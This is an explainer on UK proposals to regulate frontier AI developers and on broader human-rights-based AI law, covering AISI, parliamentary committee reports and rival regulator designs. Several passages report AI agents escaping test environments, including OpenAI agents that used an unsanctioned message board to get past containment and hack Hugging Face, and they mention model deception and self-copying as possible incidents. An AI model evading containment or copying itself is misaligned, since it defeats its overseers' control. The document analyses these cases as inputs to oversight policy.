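# A UK law on frontier AI developers, and its fit with EU rules and the Council of Europe AI treaty

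## How the UK governs AI now, and the bill promised since 2024

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence. Regulators of particular fields, such as broadcasting, medicines or competition, apply their existing powers when firms in those fields use AI. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable new models, with the agreement of the companies that make them. In 2024 the Labour Party promised to add binding rules for those companies. By early December 2026 the Labour government had published no bill, and two of its ministers had publicly argued against one.

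Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though UK law has no fixed definition of a frontier model. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. There are roughly three views on what Parliament should do. Some people want a narrow law on frontier developers, others want a broader AI law built on human rights, and the government prefers targeted powers with no general law. They disagree partly about which stage a law should regulate, from developing a model to using it.

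### Models, providers and deployers

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to sift job applications. Such software is common. In October 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights that every business can now buy tools that scan CVs, often built on a large language model (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). In the supermarket's case, an AI company trained the language model, a software firm built the CV scanner on top of it, and the supermarket runs the scanner on applicants.

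A rule on the model applies to the trained system itself, whatever anyone later uses it for. Parliament could, for instance, forbid a model's release until a tester has checked whether it helps people break into computer networks. That rule would not address CV scanning, though the CV scanner would then run on a model that had passed the check.

A rule on the provider applies to the organisation that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. UK proposals usually call this organisation the developer. The AI company might have to report serious incidents or open its safety records to an inspector. The software firm is also a provider, of the scanner, and a law could make it check whether the scanner marks down women or older applicants before selling it. A rule on a model also has to bind a provider, because a model cannot be fined. Such rules are harder to apply to open-weight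 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the provider cannot recall copies after release.

A rule on deployers applies to the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the supermarket. UK law already places substantial duties on deployers. An employer may not reject applicants because of their race or sex, whether a manager or a program does the sifting, and it must handle their personal data lawfully.

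A deployer may be held responsible for a decision whose workings it cannot examine. Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, asked who is ultimately responsible when one firm writes an algorithm, another adapts it and a third buys the result. She suggested looking for whoever profits, as one would with a car maker. Kevin Fong, a hospital doctor, replied that heart-tracing machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis, but the doctor remains responsible because medical training covers how the machine works and where it fails. He said nobody can examine some AI systems in that way, and he was uncertain how to apportion responsibility when a doctor relies on one. A supermarket's personnel office would be less able than a consultant anaesthetist to assess such a system.

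### Five principles and the existing regulators

The UK's present approach concentrates on deployers. It dates from 29 March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented a white paper (a formal statement of policy) to Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), in her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, listed its five principles:

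- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

For the supermarket, these would mean roughly that the scanner works reliably and resists tampering, applicants can find out that software read their CV, the scanner does not mark people down unfairly, someone at the company is accountable for it, and rejected applicants can challenge the result.

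The government left the principles to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. These include Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Competition and Markets Authority, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the white paper. The government did not put the principles into law. Regulators are supposed to consider them when using powers they have under other laws, so a supermarket that offers rejected applicants no way to complain breaks no AI law. The data protection regulator could act only if the supermarket had broken data protection law. The policy paper *From Turing to Tomorrow* sums up the strategy as governing AI "at point of use" while leaving the technology and its infrastructure alone.

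Labour kept this design after it won the July 2024 general election. Baroness Lloyd, then a minister in both the business and the technology departments, defended it in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She argued that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, because AI has a very wide range of uses and regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. She pointed out that the Online Safety Act and data protection law already cover some AI. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators, asking each for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation".

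Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has pressed for an AI law since 2023, asked her what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that recruitment is one such field, along with employment and large parts of the public sector, such as benefits and tax administration. He added that very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI outside safety-critical areas like medicine. He is a critic whose institute campaigns for stronger regulation, but his description fits the CV scanner. The equality and data protection bodies can each examine part of what the supermarket does with it, but neither is responsible for testing the language model before its release.

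### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the only public body that tests models before release, but it has no power to require developers to allow this. Sunak's government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in its response to the white paper consultation, called it the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. Labour changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name in February 2025. Birtwistle told the committee that the institute's scope had narrowed to match, and that its stated agenda no longer included algorithmic bias. Testing whether a CV scanner treats women fairly is therefore outside its remit.

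AISI is not a regulator, and a company that declines to give it a model breaks no rule. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee from here on) said in *Guardrails for growth* that the institute's work relies on voluntary cooperation and that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

The institute's own existence is no better protected. Parliament never legislated to create it, and until July 2026 it was a unit inside a government department. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned in the June debate that a future government could repurpose AISI or shut it "overnight". He had drafted a bill to make it an independent body with statutory functions, including testing before and after release, but the bill was not selected in the ballot that decides which peers' bills get time. Lord Harper, a former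 Conservative minister, praised AISI in the same debate but opposed a single AI regulator, so praise for the institute does not show whether someone supports a new law. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, written for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

### The promise and the delays

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models, and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, finds the wording that followed weeks later more tentative.

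That second version came in the King's Speech of July 2024. A King's Speech, written by ministers and read out by the monarch, lists the laws a government plans for the coming session of Parliament. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the government undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. The printed text gives a bill's name in square brackets after a sentence that announces one, as in the preceding sentence on employment rights, but no name follows the sentence on AI. From the start, the government had committed itself to seeking a law but not to introducing a bill in that session.

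Little public progress followed. The next step was meant to be a public consultation, but in October 2025 Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had slipped into the new year, "if rumours are to be believed". He said the government described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would mean systems more capable than any then on sale. Birtwistle expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. On that reading, it would not have covered the language model in the supermarket's scanner either.

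On 17 November 2025, Lord Holmes asked the government when it would publish the consultation and when it would introduce a bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025). In the June 2026 debate, Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, was still asking when the consultation would begin.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention artificial intelligence. The accompanying briefing notes, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), list 37 bills, some of them drafts, and none is an AI bill. AI appears in the notes on the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxes", trials in which ministers relax or suspend existing rules for a time, under controls, so that firms can test new products in real conditions. If a trial goes well, the rule change can become permanent. In the notes, the government says the bill "is not about deregulation"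 and promises safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, feared in the June debate that it would let ministers switch off laws permanently. The bill places no requirement on developers of frontier models. The list also includes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the Cyber Bill), which deals with the security of services the public relies on.

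Several peers in the June debate wanted to know why the promise had disappeared. Lord Watson, another Labour peer, said the government had dropped it for a weaker approach and left a gap, because some serious risks arise while a company is developing a model, before anybody uses it. Lord Harper asked the minister for the reasons. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd answered that AI should be regulated at the point of use because it has many applications and regulators know their sectors. That supports letting employment and health regulators judge how employers and hospitals use AI, but it does not explain why the government no longer wanted requirements on the handful of companies covered by the manifesto, whose models reach every sector.

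Baroness Alexander had also asked whether ministers would make testing before deployment compulsory for high-risk AI. In the speech, the minister praised AISI's collaboration with the AI companies but did not say whether testing would become compulsory. The government's internal work on compulsory pre-release testing lapsed during Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister.

On 16 July 2026, days before he left office, a minister made an open-ended commitment in the Lords: "We will legislate where we need to." He added that the government would always look for gaps in the law. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints the exchange.

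### A new prime minister and new departments

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and immediately abolished the department that had written the white paper and housed AISI. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, sets out how that department's responsibilities were divided. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. A new AI Taskforce sits in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Science and innovation moved to the business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds. Online safety went to the culture department. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government' on first day* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI, with a post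 in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and a right to attend Cabinet.

The change brings AI policy close to the prime minister and means it is represented in Cabinet. But Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. She argues that the old department could consider AI as a whole, alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, whereas the new minister's duties are split between two departments and the government's digital service belongs to neither. She expects this to make coordination harder. Her article is about Whitehall in general, not the promised bill, but a bill on frontier developers would need that coordination because AISI answers to the Cabinet Office while the business department handles relations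 with industry.

The new government has not revived the promise of a bill. Burnham's government has not yet had a King's Speech, and the parliamentary session that opened in May was still running in November, so the programme drawn up under Starmer remains the latest. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that Narayan would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He reasoned that the UK lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told her that the minister was overstating the law, because training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to a civil claim from the owners but is not banned.

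On 1 December, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably involved AI tools, Burnham offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, noted that Burnham made no commitment to new laws alongside them. Within a week, Reynolds told the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

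### Lord Holmes's bill

The closest thing to an AI bill that Parliament has considered is Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which was a different kind of law from the one Labour promised for companies that train language models. According to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, it would have created an AI Authority to keep sector regulators in line with one another and deal with the gaps between them. Such an authority would have had reason to examine who protects job applicants, for example. Opening the debate on the bill in March 2024, Lord Holmes asked for legislation that was "principles-based and outcomes-focused" (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). In June 2026 he was still asking for principles with statutory force, along with "AI responsible officers" in businesses, labelling to deal with the use of creative work,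 and public engagement.

Holmes introduced the bill on 22 November 2023, and it reached its third and last main stage in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). Twelve days later Sunak called a general election, and the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved because it had not passed both Houses. Holmes reintroduced the same text on 4 March 2025, but it went no further than its formal first reading, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows.

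It was a private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer puts forward without the government. Whittaker notes in *AI Regulations for the UK?*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, that relatively few such bills from the Lords become law. Parliamentary procedure explains most of this. The government controls nearly all the time in the House of Commons. Private members' bills share a few Fridays each session, and those from the Lords wait behind those from MPs. A new public authority also costs money, and only a minister can ask the Commons to authorise the spending. A government with a majority can vote the bill down, but it seldom needs to, because the bill will fail anyway if it gets no time.

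### No government text, and two European instruments

No government bill text exists, even in draft. Anyone who compares "the UK bill" with laws elsewhere is therefore using a proposal, whether the manifesto pledge, Lord Holmes's bill, or a scheme from a committee or campaign group. These proposals differ on whom they would bind. The two European instruments used in the comparison, the EU rules and the Council of Europe AI treaty, are also easy to confuse.

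The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sorts AI systems by risk and adds rules for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A British company that puts an AI system on the EU market has to comply with it, even though it is not UK law.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Convention) opened for signature in September 2024. The UK has signed the treaty but has not ratified it, so the UK is not legally bound by it.

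The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and older than it. It is based in Strasbourg and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The UK is still a member, although it left the EU in 2020.

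## The case for a law on developers of the most capable models

The Business Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the most detailed recent case in Parliament for binding rules on frontier developers. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. The committee can recommend a law but cannot make the government introduce one.

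The Business Committee's argument begins with the economy. It cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee calculates that growth at the top of that range would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But it expects people and firms to adopt AI on that scale only if they trust it, so it sees safety rules as a help to growth. It believes trust has been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. However, the OECD estimates cover AI's overall effect, and do not show how much of the gain depends on trust or how much trust a law on a few developers would create.

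The committee also argues for a law on security grounds, citing a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about hostile groups' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. Supporters of a law can now cite a broader warning from AISI. In a letter that the prime minister read out to MPs, the institute said that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that it was highly uncertain (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

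Neither argument alone shows that the UK needs a new law, since companies already cooperate with AISI. The committee responds that voluntary cooperation is not guaranteed when it matters most. A company can withhold a new model from testers, stay silent about an incident, or release a model that AISI considers unsafe. The committee also argues on principle that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

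### Ten gaps in the UK's framework

The committee identifies ten gaps, from the training of a model to compensation for people it harms, and makes recommendations on each.

No UK law defines how much risk from a frontier model is too much, so developers set their own limits. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 major companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and prepare a process for any model that crossed one. A company might, for example, decide not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, but the company would also decide what counts as substantial. The committee wants the harms and the acceptable risks to be defined, with researchers advising and government making the final decision. Several of its other proposals depend on these definitions, because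 a regulator needs a standard for deciding which models to block.

The second gap is access to models, which now depends on developers' consent and which the committee wants backed by statutory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models, but warn that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. A law granting access would need to specify what kind, because a company could comply with a loosely worded one by only letting testers type questions into the finished product. Testers learn more when they can switch off a model's safeguards or examine its inner workings.

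Many of a company's safety claims concern the company itself, so access to its models is not enough to check them. A developer may say that it guards its models against theft, or that its staff act when monitoring software raises an alarm. The committee wants independent experts to verify such claims. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic, for example, had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good reason to redact such evidence, since details of its defences would help an attacker. A verifier with a legal right to the full evidence could read it in confidence and tell the public whether the conclusion holds. Andy Burnham told Byrne that he too wanted independent verification, perhaps by experts working inside the companies. The committee also thinks that the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance,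 the testing and checking of AI systems for others.

Another gap is the period before release, when developers use new models internally to write software and run experiments, and nobody outside the company can see them. AISI wrote in its letter that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, recalled in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. A law that applied only from release would not have covered that test. The Business Committee therefore wants controls on training and internal use, including enforceable containment.

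The committee also wants evidence of safety before release. The developer would then have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. Under a power of access, a public tester has to look for dangers, and the model can go on sale if the tester runs out of time. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, has also called for testing before release. In September the committee had asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). No test can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use, so a law would have to settle for good evidence about specific dangers, which somebody would again have to name.

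Flaws matter more in open-weight models, because the developer cannot correct the copies that people already have. The committee wants stronger safeguards before any open-weight release. It notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing more of these models, whose low cost will probably speed their spread. A UK law would have least force over these models because, as the committee accepts, most of the leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction.

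Mandatory incident reporting, which the committee wants, is a more modest request. A British company that loses its customers' personal data must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, but no equivalent rule requires a frontier developer to report that a model got round its safeguards. The committee's September questions to the companies mentioned deception by a model, unauthorised copying of itself, and signs that human control may be failing, which suggests that it might define an incident broadly. Onwurah asked the AI minister that month what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Burnham has since said that developers should report incidents rapidly.

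No public body has a general power to restrict or halt the deployment of a frontier model because it is dangerous. If AISI concluded that a model would help criminals break into hospital networks, but the developer disagreed after running its own tests, the developer could still release it. The committee wants a power to stop such a release. The government would learn about a danger through access and reporting, but without this power ministers might only be able to ask the company to wait.

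The committee considers the current means of redress inadequate. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights made the related objection that large developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

The last gap is in whistleblower protection. UK employment law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health and safety. An engineer who reports colleagues for skipping a safety test may struggle to qualify, since no law required the test. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its inquiry opened on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. Better protection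 would matter more if the other proposals became law, because regulators often learn of breaches from people inside the company.

Parliament could close some of the ten gaps without a dedicated frontier AI law. It could protect whistleblowers by amending employment law, and require incident reports through an existing regulator. The committee has said it will measure the protections proposed in the Cyber Bill against the evidence it hears. The argument for a dedicated law is strongest for powers over training, release and withdrawal, which are harder to add to an existing regime because no regulator currently supervises the development of general-purpose models.

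### A duty to prevent harm

Filling each gap with a specific rule would address the known risks. The committee also proposes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

British employers already have a duty of this kind. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty applies even to new machines that no rule mentions, and in a prosecution the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

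The OpenAI incident shows how the two kinds of law would differ for AI. According to Onwurah's letter, the agents got past their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Containment rules written a year earlier might well have omitted message boards, and a company that followed all of them would have complied. Under a general duty, a regulator could ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to contain its agents, including against routes that no rule mentioned. The company would have to look for weaknesses the government had not thought of, which makes sense when the company knows the system far better than the government.

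The duty also has weaknesses. A developer cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do with a general-purpose model, so Parliament would have to limit the duty to reasonable precautions, or to certain serious harms. Until a regulator issued guidance or a court decided a case, companies would not know how much they had to do. Large companies could pay lawyers to advise them, but a start-up might avoid the market. The duty is also easiest to apply after an accident, when an investigator can ask what the company should have done, and that is too late if the harm is irreversible.

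Because of these weaknesses, the committee proposes the duty alongside specific powers rather than as a replacement for them. It lists five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, the duty to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. The committee's programme is wider than the manifesto pledge to regulate a handful of companies, and its digital rights framework overlaps with what supporters of a broader AI law want.

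### Who should hold the powers

AISI is the obvious candidate to enforce a frontier law because it has the staff and the experience. But the committee credits the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. Enforcement could put the cooperation at risk. A company may show its weaknesses to a research body that will help fix them, but it has less reason to if that body can also fine it or block its product.

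The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper that drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, opposed making AISI a regulator for this reason. It recommended putting AISI on a statutory footing as an independent technical body with no regulatory powers. One of its models was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on the use of health data and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office. As a warning, it cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which an earlier government had meant to make independent but never did. The institute thought this made the centre less effective.

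ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, instead wants AISI itself to become the regulator. Its short plan, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would give AISI authority to license developers and enforce safety standards. The practical argument for this is that few people can test a frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower pay than the private sector offers. A second public body would have to recruit from the same small group or rely on AISI for technical judgements.

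That reliance weakens the case for separation, because AISI's present relationship with developers would change even if the regulator were a separate organisation. If a regulator blocks a model because of AISI's test results, the developer has nearly as much reason to be guarded with AISI as if AISI had made the decision. A legal power could give testers access, but it would not make engineers volunteer their concerns. Separation still has some value. AISI could keep publishing research without each paper seeming to be a step towards prosecution, and a regulator could overrule AISI's scientists but would have to explain why.

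### Rival designs for a regulator

The proposals also differ on how much to regulate, and when to start.

In a September 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute wanted the government to go slowly. Press reports at the time suggested that the government's bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The institute supported the general direction but advised against copying the commitments into an act, since not all of them translate easily into law. For example, if the law merely held companies to their promise to set their own thresholds, the most careless company could comply by setting the loosest threshold.

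The institute proposed a narrow first bill that would require well-resourced developers to manage and report risks, exempt those with few resources, and build up the government's own expertise. A later bill might create a new regulator, with ministers perhaps holding powers in the interim. The institute also insisted on more money for existing regulators, to which the government had given £10 million for AI work, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. It was more relaxed about open models than the Business Committee is now, judging that their effect had so far been positive and that any restriction would need a high standard of evidence.

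This caution rested on a judgement that frontier systems then posed only limited risks to cyber, biological and national security, which did not yet justify a restrictive approach. Later events have weakened that judgement. By the time the Business Committee wrote, AI agents had broken out of test environments, and Burnham told Byrne that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A staged plan can still be sensible, but its first stage would now have to do more than build expertise.

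ControlAI's plan would begin with three types of licence. A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale.) To get a training licence, the developer would have to present plans for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down. Data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, with automatic approval if they do not make the model significantly more capable.

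The two thresholds cover very different groups. A data centre running at 10^17 operations a second would take a little over three years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and one ten times as powerful would take about four months. The compute licence would therefore apply to many centres that could not realistically train a frontier model on their own. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, would reach the limit at their rated speed. The application licence would apply even more widely. The software firm that sold the supermarket its CV scanner would need one, even if approval were automatic. ControlAI's scheme would license a large part of the AI industry, whereas Labour's pledge concerned a handful of companies.

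ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities, even in models below the thresholds. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. Banning the last of these capabilities would prohibit something companies already do, according to AISI's letter. ControlAI would accept this because it regards the uncontrolled development of superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Someone who thinks the danger is real but manageable would want to control the practice, as the Business Committee does, rather than ban it.

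*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper by Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman, proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. The law would set the result a developer must achieve, such as keeping a dangerous model secure from theft, and leave the method to the developer, subject to the regulator's judgement. This is closer to the duty to prevent harm than to a licence. It differs from that duty mainly in timing, because a regulator can question a developer about the principles while a model is still in training. The paper deals separately with biological design tools, which are AI systems that help scientists design proteins or organisms. These tools are usually much smaller than frontier language models, so a law that applied only above a high training-compute threshold could miss them.

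An independent research group has also called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. That would put the main control at release, whereas ControlAI's training licence would put it before the model exists. Waiting for release lets regulators judge a finished model, but by then the developer has paid for training and may already be using the model internally. Regulators can prevent this by acting before training, but they then have to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

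Peers have proposed an emergency shutdown power, which would come at the other end of the process from a licence. ControlAI's plan would similarly let an AI Security Board order the shutdown of a model or an application. An emergency power costs companies almost nothing in ordinary times, which makes it easier to support than a licence. It works only if the government learns of the danger in time and someone within its reach can still turn the system off. Without incident reporting, ministers might not know when to use the power. It would also do little about an open-weight model that people had already copied to their own machines.

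Parliament could combine several of these ideas, such as a duty on developers, a power of access and an emergency power, but some of the others conflict. AISI cannot be both the regulator and a body with no regulatory powers. Low-resource developers cannot be exempt at first, as the Tony Blair Institute proposed, and also subject to ControlAI's bans. People can therefore all support "a frontier AI law" while disagreeing about most of its contents.

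### Public support

Supporters of regulation often say the public agrees with them. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, puts public support for an independent regulator at 89%, and credits the figure to 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation. He does not give the sample size or the wording of the question. The wording matters a great deal because many people will favour an independent regulator if the question mentions no drawbacks, but fewer might if it added that new AI products could reach Britain later.

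Lord Holmes uses the figure to support the AI Authority in his bill. Someone could want that coordinating body and have no opinion on licences for training frontier models. The figure is reasonable evidence that a government could create some kind of AI regulator without facing public hostility, but it does not help to choose between the designs.

### Would the rules go out of date?

A common objection is that AI changes quickly and Parliament may legislate too slowly to keep up. Lord Harper raised it in the June 2026 debate. According to Parallel Parliament, he preferred a set of principles that existing regulators would adopt and balance against their duties on growth and innovation.

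Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount three years ago, and in a few years a model trained with less may match it. If an act of Parliament fixed ControlAI's training threshold, the law would over time miss dangerous models below it and still cover models above it that had become ordinary.

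Supporters mostly answer that the act should not contain a numerical threshold. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to set the aims and powers, and to leave thresholds, evaluation methods and access terms to bodies that can revise them. ControlAI would let its proposed AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, redefine the thresholds. The Business Committee agrees that regulation will have to become more flexible. A duty to prevent harm is the most flexible option, because it need not mention any particular technique or measure of scale.

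This answers the worry about dates well, but it creates other problems. Parliament would vote for powers without knowing how a regulator would use them, and a company could not tell from the act whether its next model would need approval. When ministers change rules by secondary legislation, MPs can normally accept or reject the change but not amend it. Lord Clement-Jones objected to the Regulating for Growth Bill because it might let ministers switch off laws, and a flexible frontier law would likewise need limits on the requirements ministers could bring into force. For instance, Parliament could require consultation before a threshold changes, or make some powers expire unless it renews them.

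Waiting for the technology to settle has not kept plans from going out of date either. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute advised against rushing the bill. Its paper counted President Biden's executive order on AI among the binding rules that developers already faced, but President Trump revoked it four months later. ControlAI's plan places its regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists.

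## The case for a broader AI law built on human rights

A law limited to frontier developers would not cover most of the AI that British employers, police forces and benefits offices use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (the Human Rights Committee) wants a law that covers those uses as well as the models behind them. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, duties that increase with the risk, and strong sanctions.

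The committee has twelve members, six from each House. It opened its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions, and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions in the report.

### Evidence from systems already in use

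Much of the evidence was about systems that public bodies already use. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights several examples on 29 October 2025 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). She estimated from police figures that facial recognition had scanned about 3 million faces so far that year, and that fewer than one scan in a thousand led to an arrest. She said an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefits reviews. Durham police had used a program to predict reoffending when deciding whether to prosecute suspects, and the program gave significant weight to postcodes.

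Carlo also described a score that determined which patients were offered a liver transplant. Sarah Meredith, a young woman, worked out that no change in her details other than her age would get her an offer, because the score favoured older patients. The system had no appeals process. Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, added that gig-economy companies use algorithms to rate workers, set their pay and decide who gets a job.

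Both witnesses campaign on these issues, and some of their examples are several years old. Several also involve fairly simple statistical tools, far smaller than a frontier model. A threshold based on training compute would miss these tools, which strengthens the case for a law on uses. But their simplicity also makes the law harder to write. Janis Wong of the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, warned that an expansive definition of AI could cover older, low-risk software. Her evidence is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) for 17 December.

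Some committee members were sceptical in October. Afzal Khan, an MP, asked whether the errors in facial recognition would disappear as the technology improved. Lord Sewell suggested that accurate software might treat people more fairly than a police officer acting on instinct, and that if so, human rights groups should argue for more of it. Carlo accepted that the Metropolitan Police's system had become much more accurate, but replied that accuracy was not the central issue, because a system that checks everyone who walks through a station is mass surveillance even if it never misidentifies anyone. Better software therefore does more to address the concern about discrimination than the concern about privacy.

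### Equality, privacy and remedies

The committee concentrates on three rights: equality, privacy, and an effective remedy for people who suffer harm.

Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a law reform charity, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that facial recognition software police had used for over a year was 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. She cited evidence the Home Office had released that month. Discrimination is already illegal, but someone who has been arrested cannot find out whether the software contributed to the case against them.

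Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether this was new in principle, since economists have always used large numbers to predict behaviour. Lefley answered that public law requires a decision about a person to take account of that person's circumstances, and that a generalisation about a group can inform the decision but not replace it. She thought the software's "veneer of neutrality" made it tempting for overstretched public services to rely on such generalisations.

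An AI system can harm privacy before anyone deploys it. Pirlot de Corbion gave the example of Clearview AI, which collected people's photographs from social media and sold a face-matching service to police forces around the world. A law that applied only to the police would not cover Clearview's collection of the photographs, so Privacy International wants safeguards at every stage. Lefley found that each of the 43 territorial police forces could write its own policy on using live facial recognition, and that there was no central testing of the software on police data.

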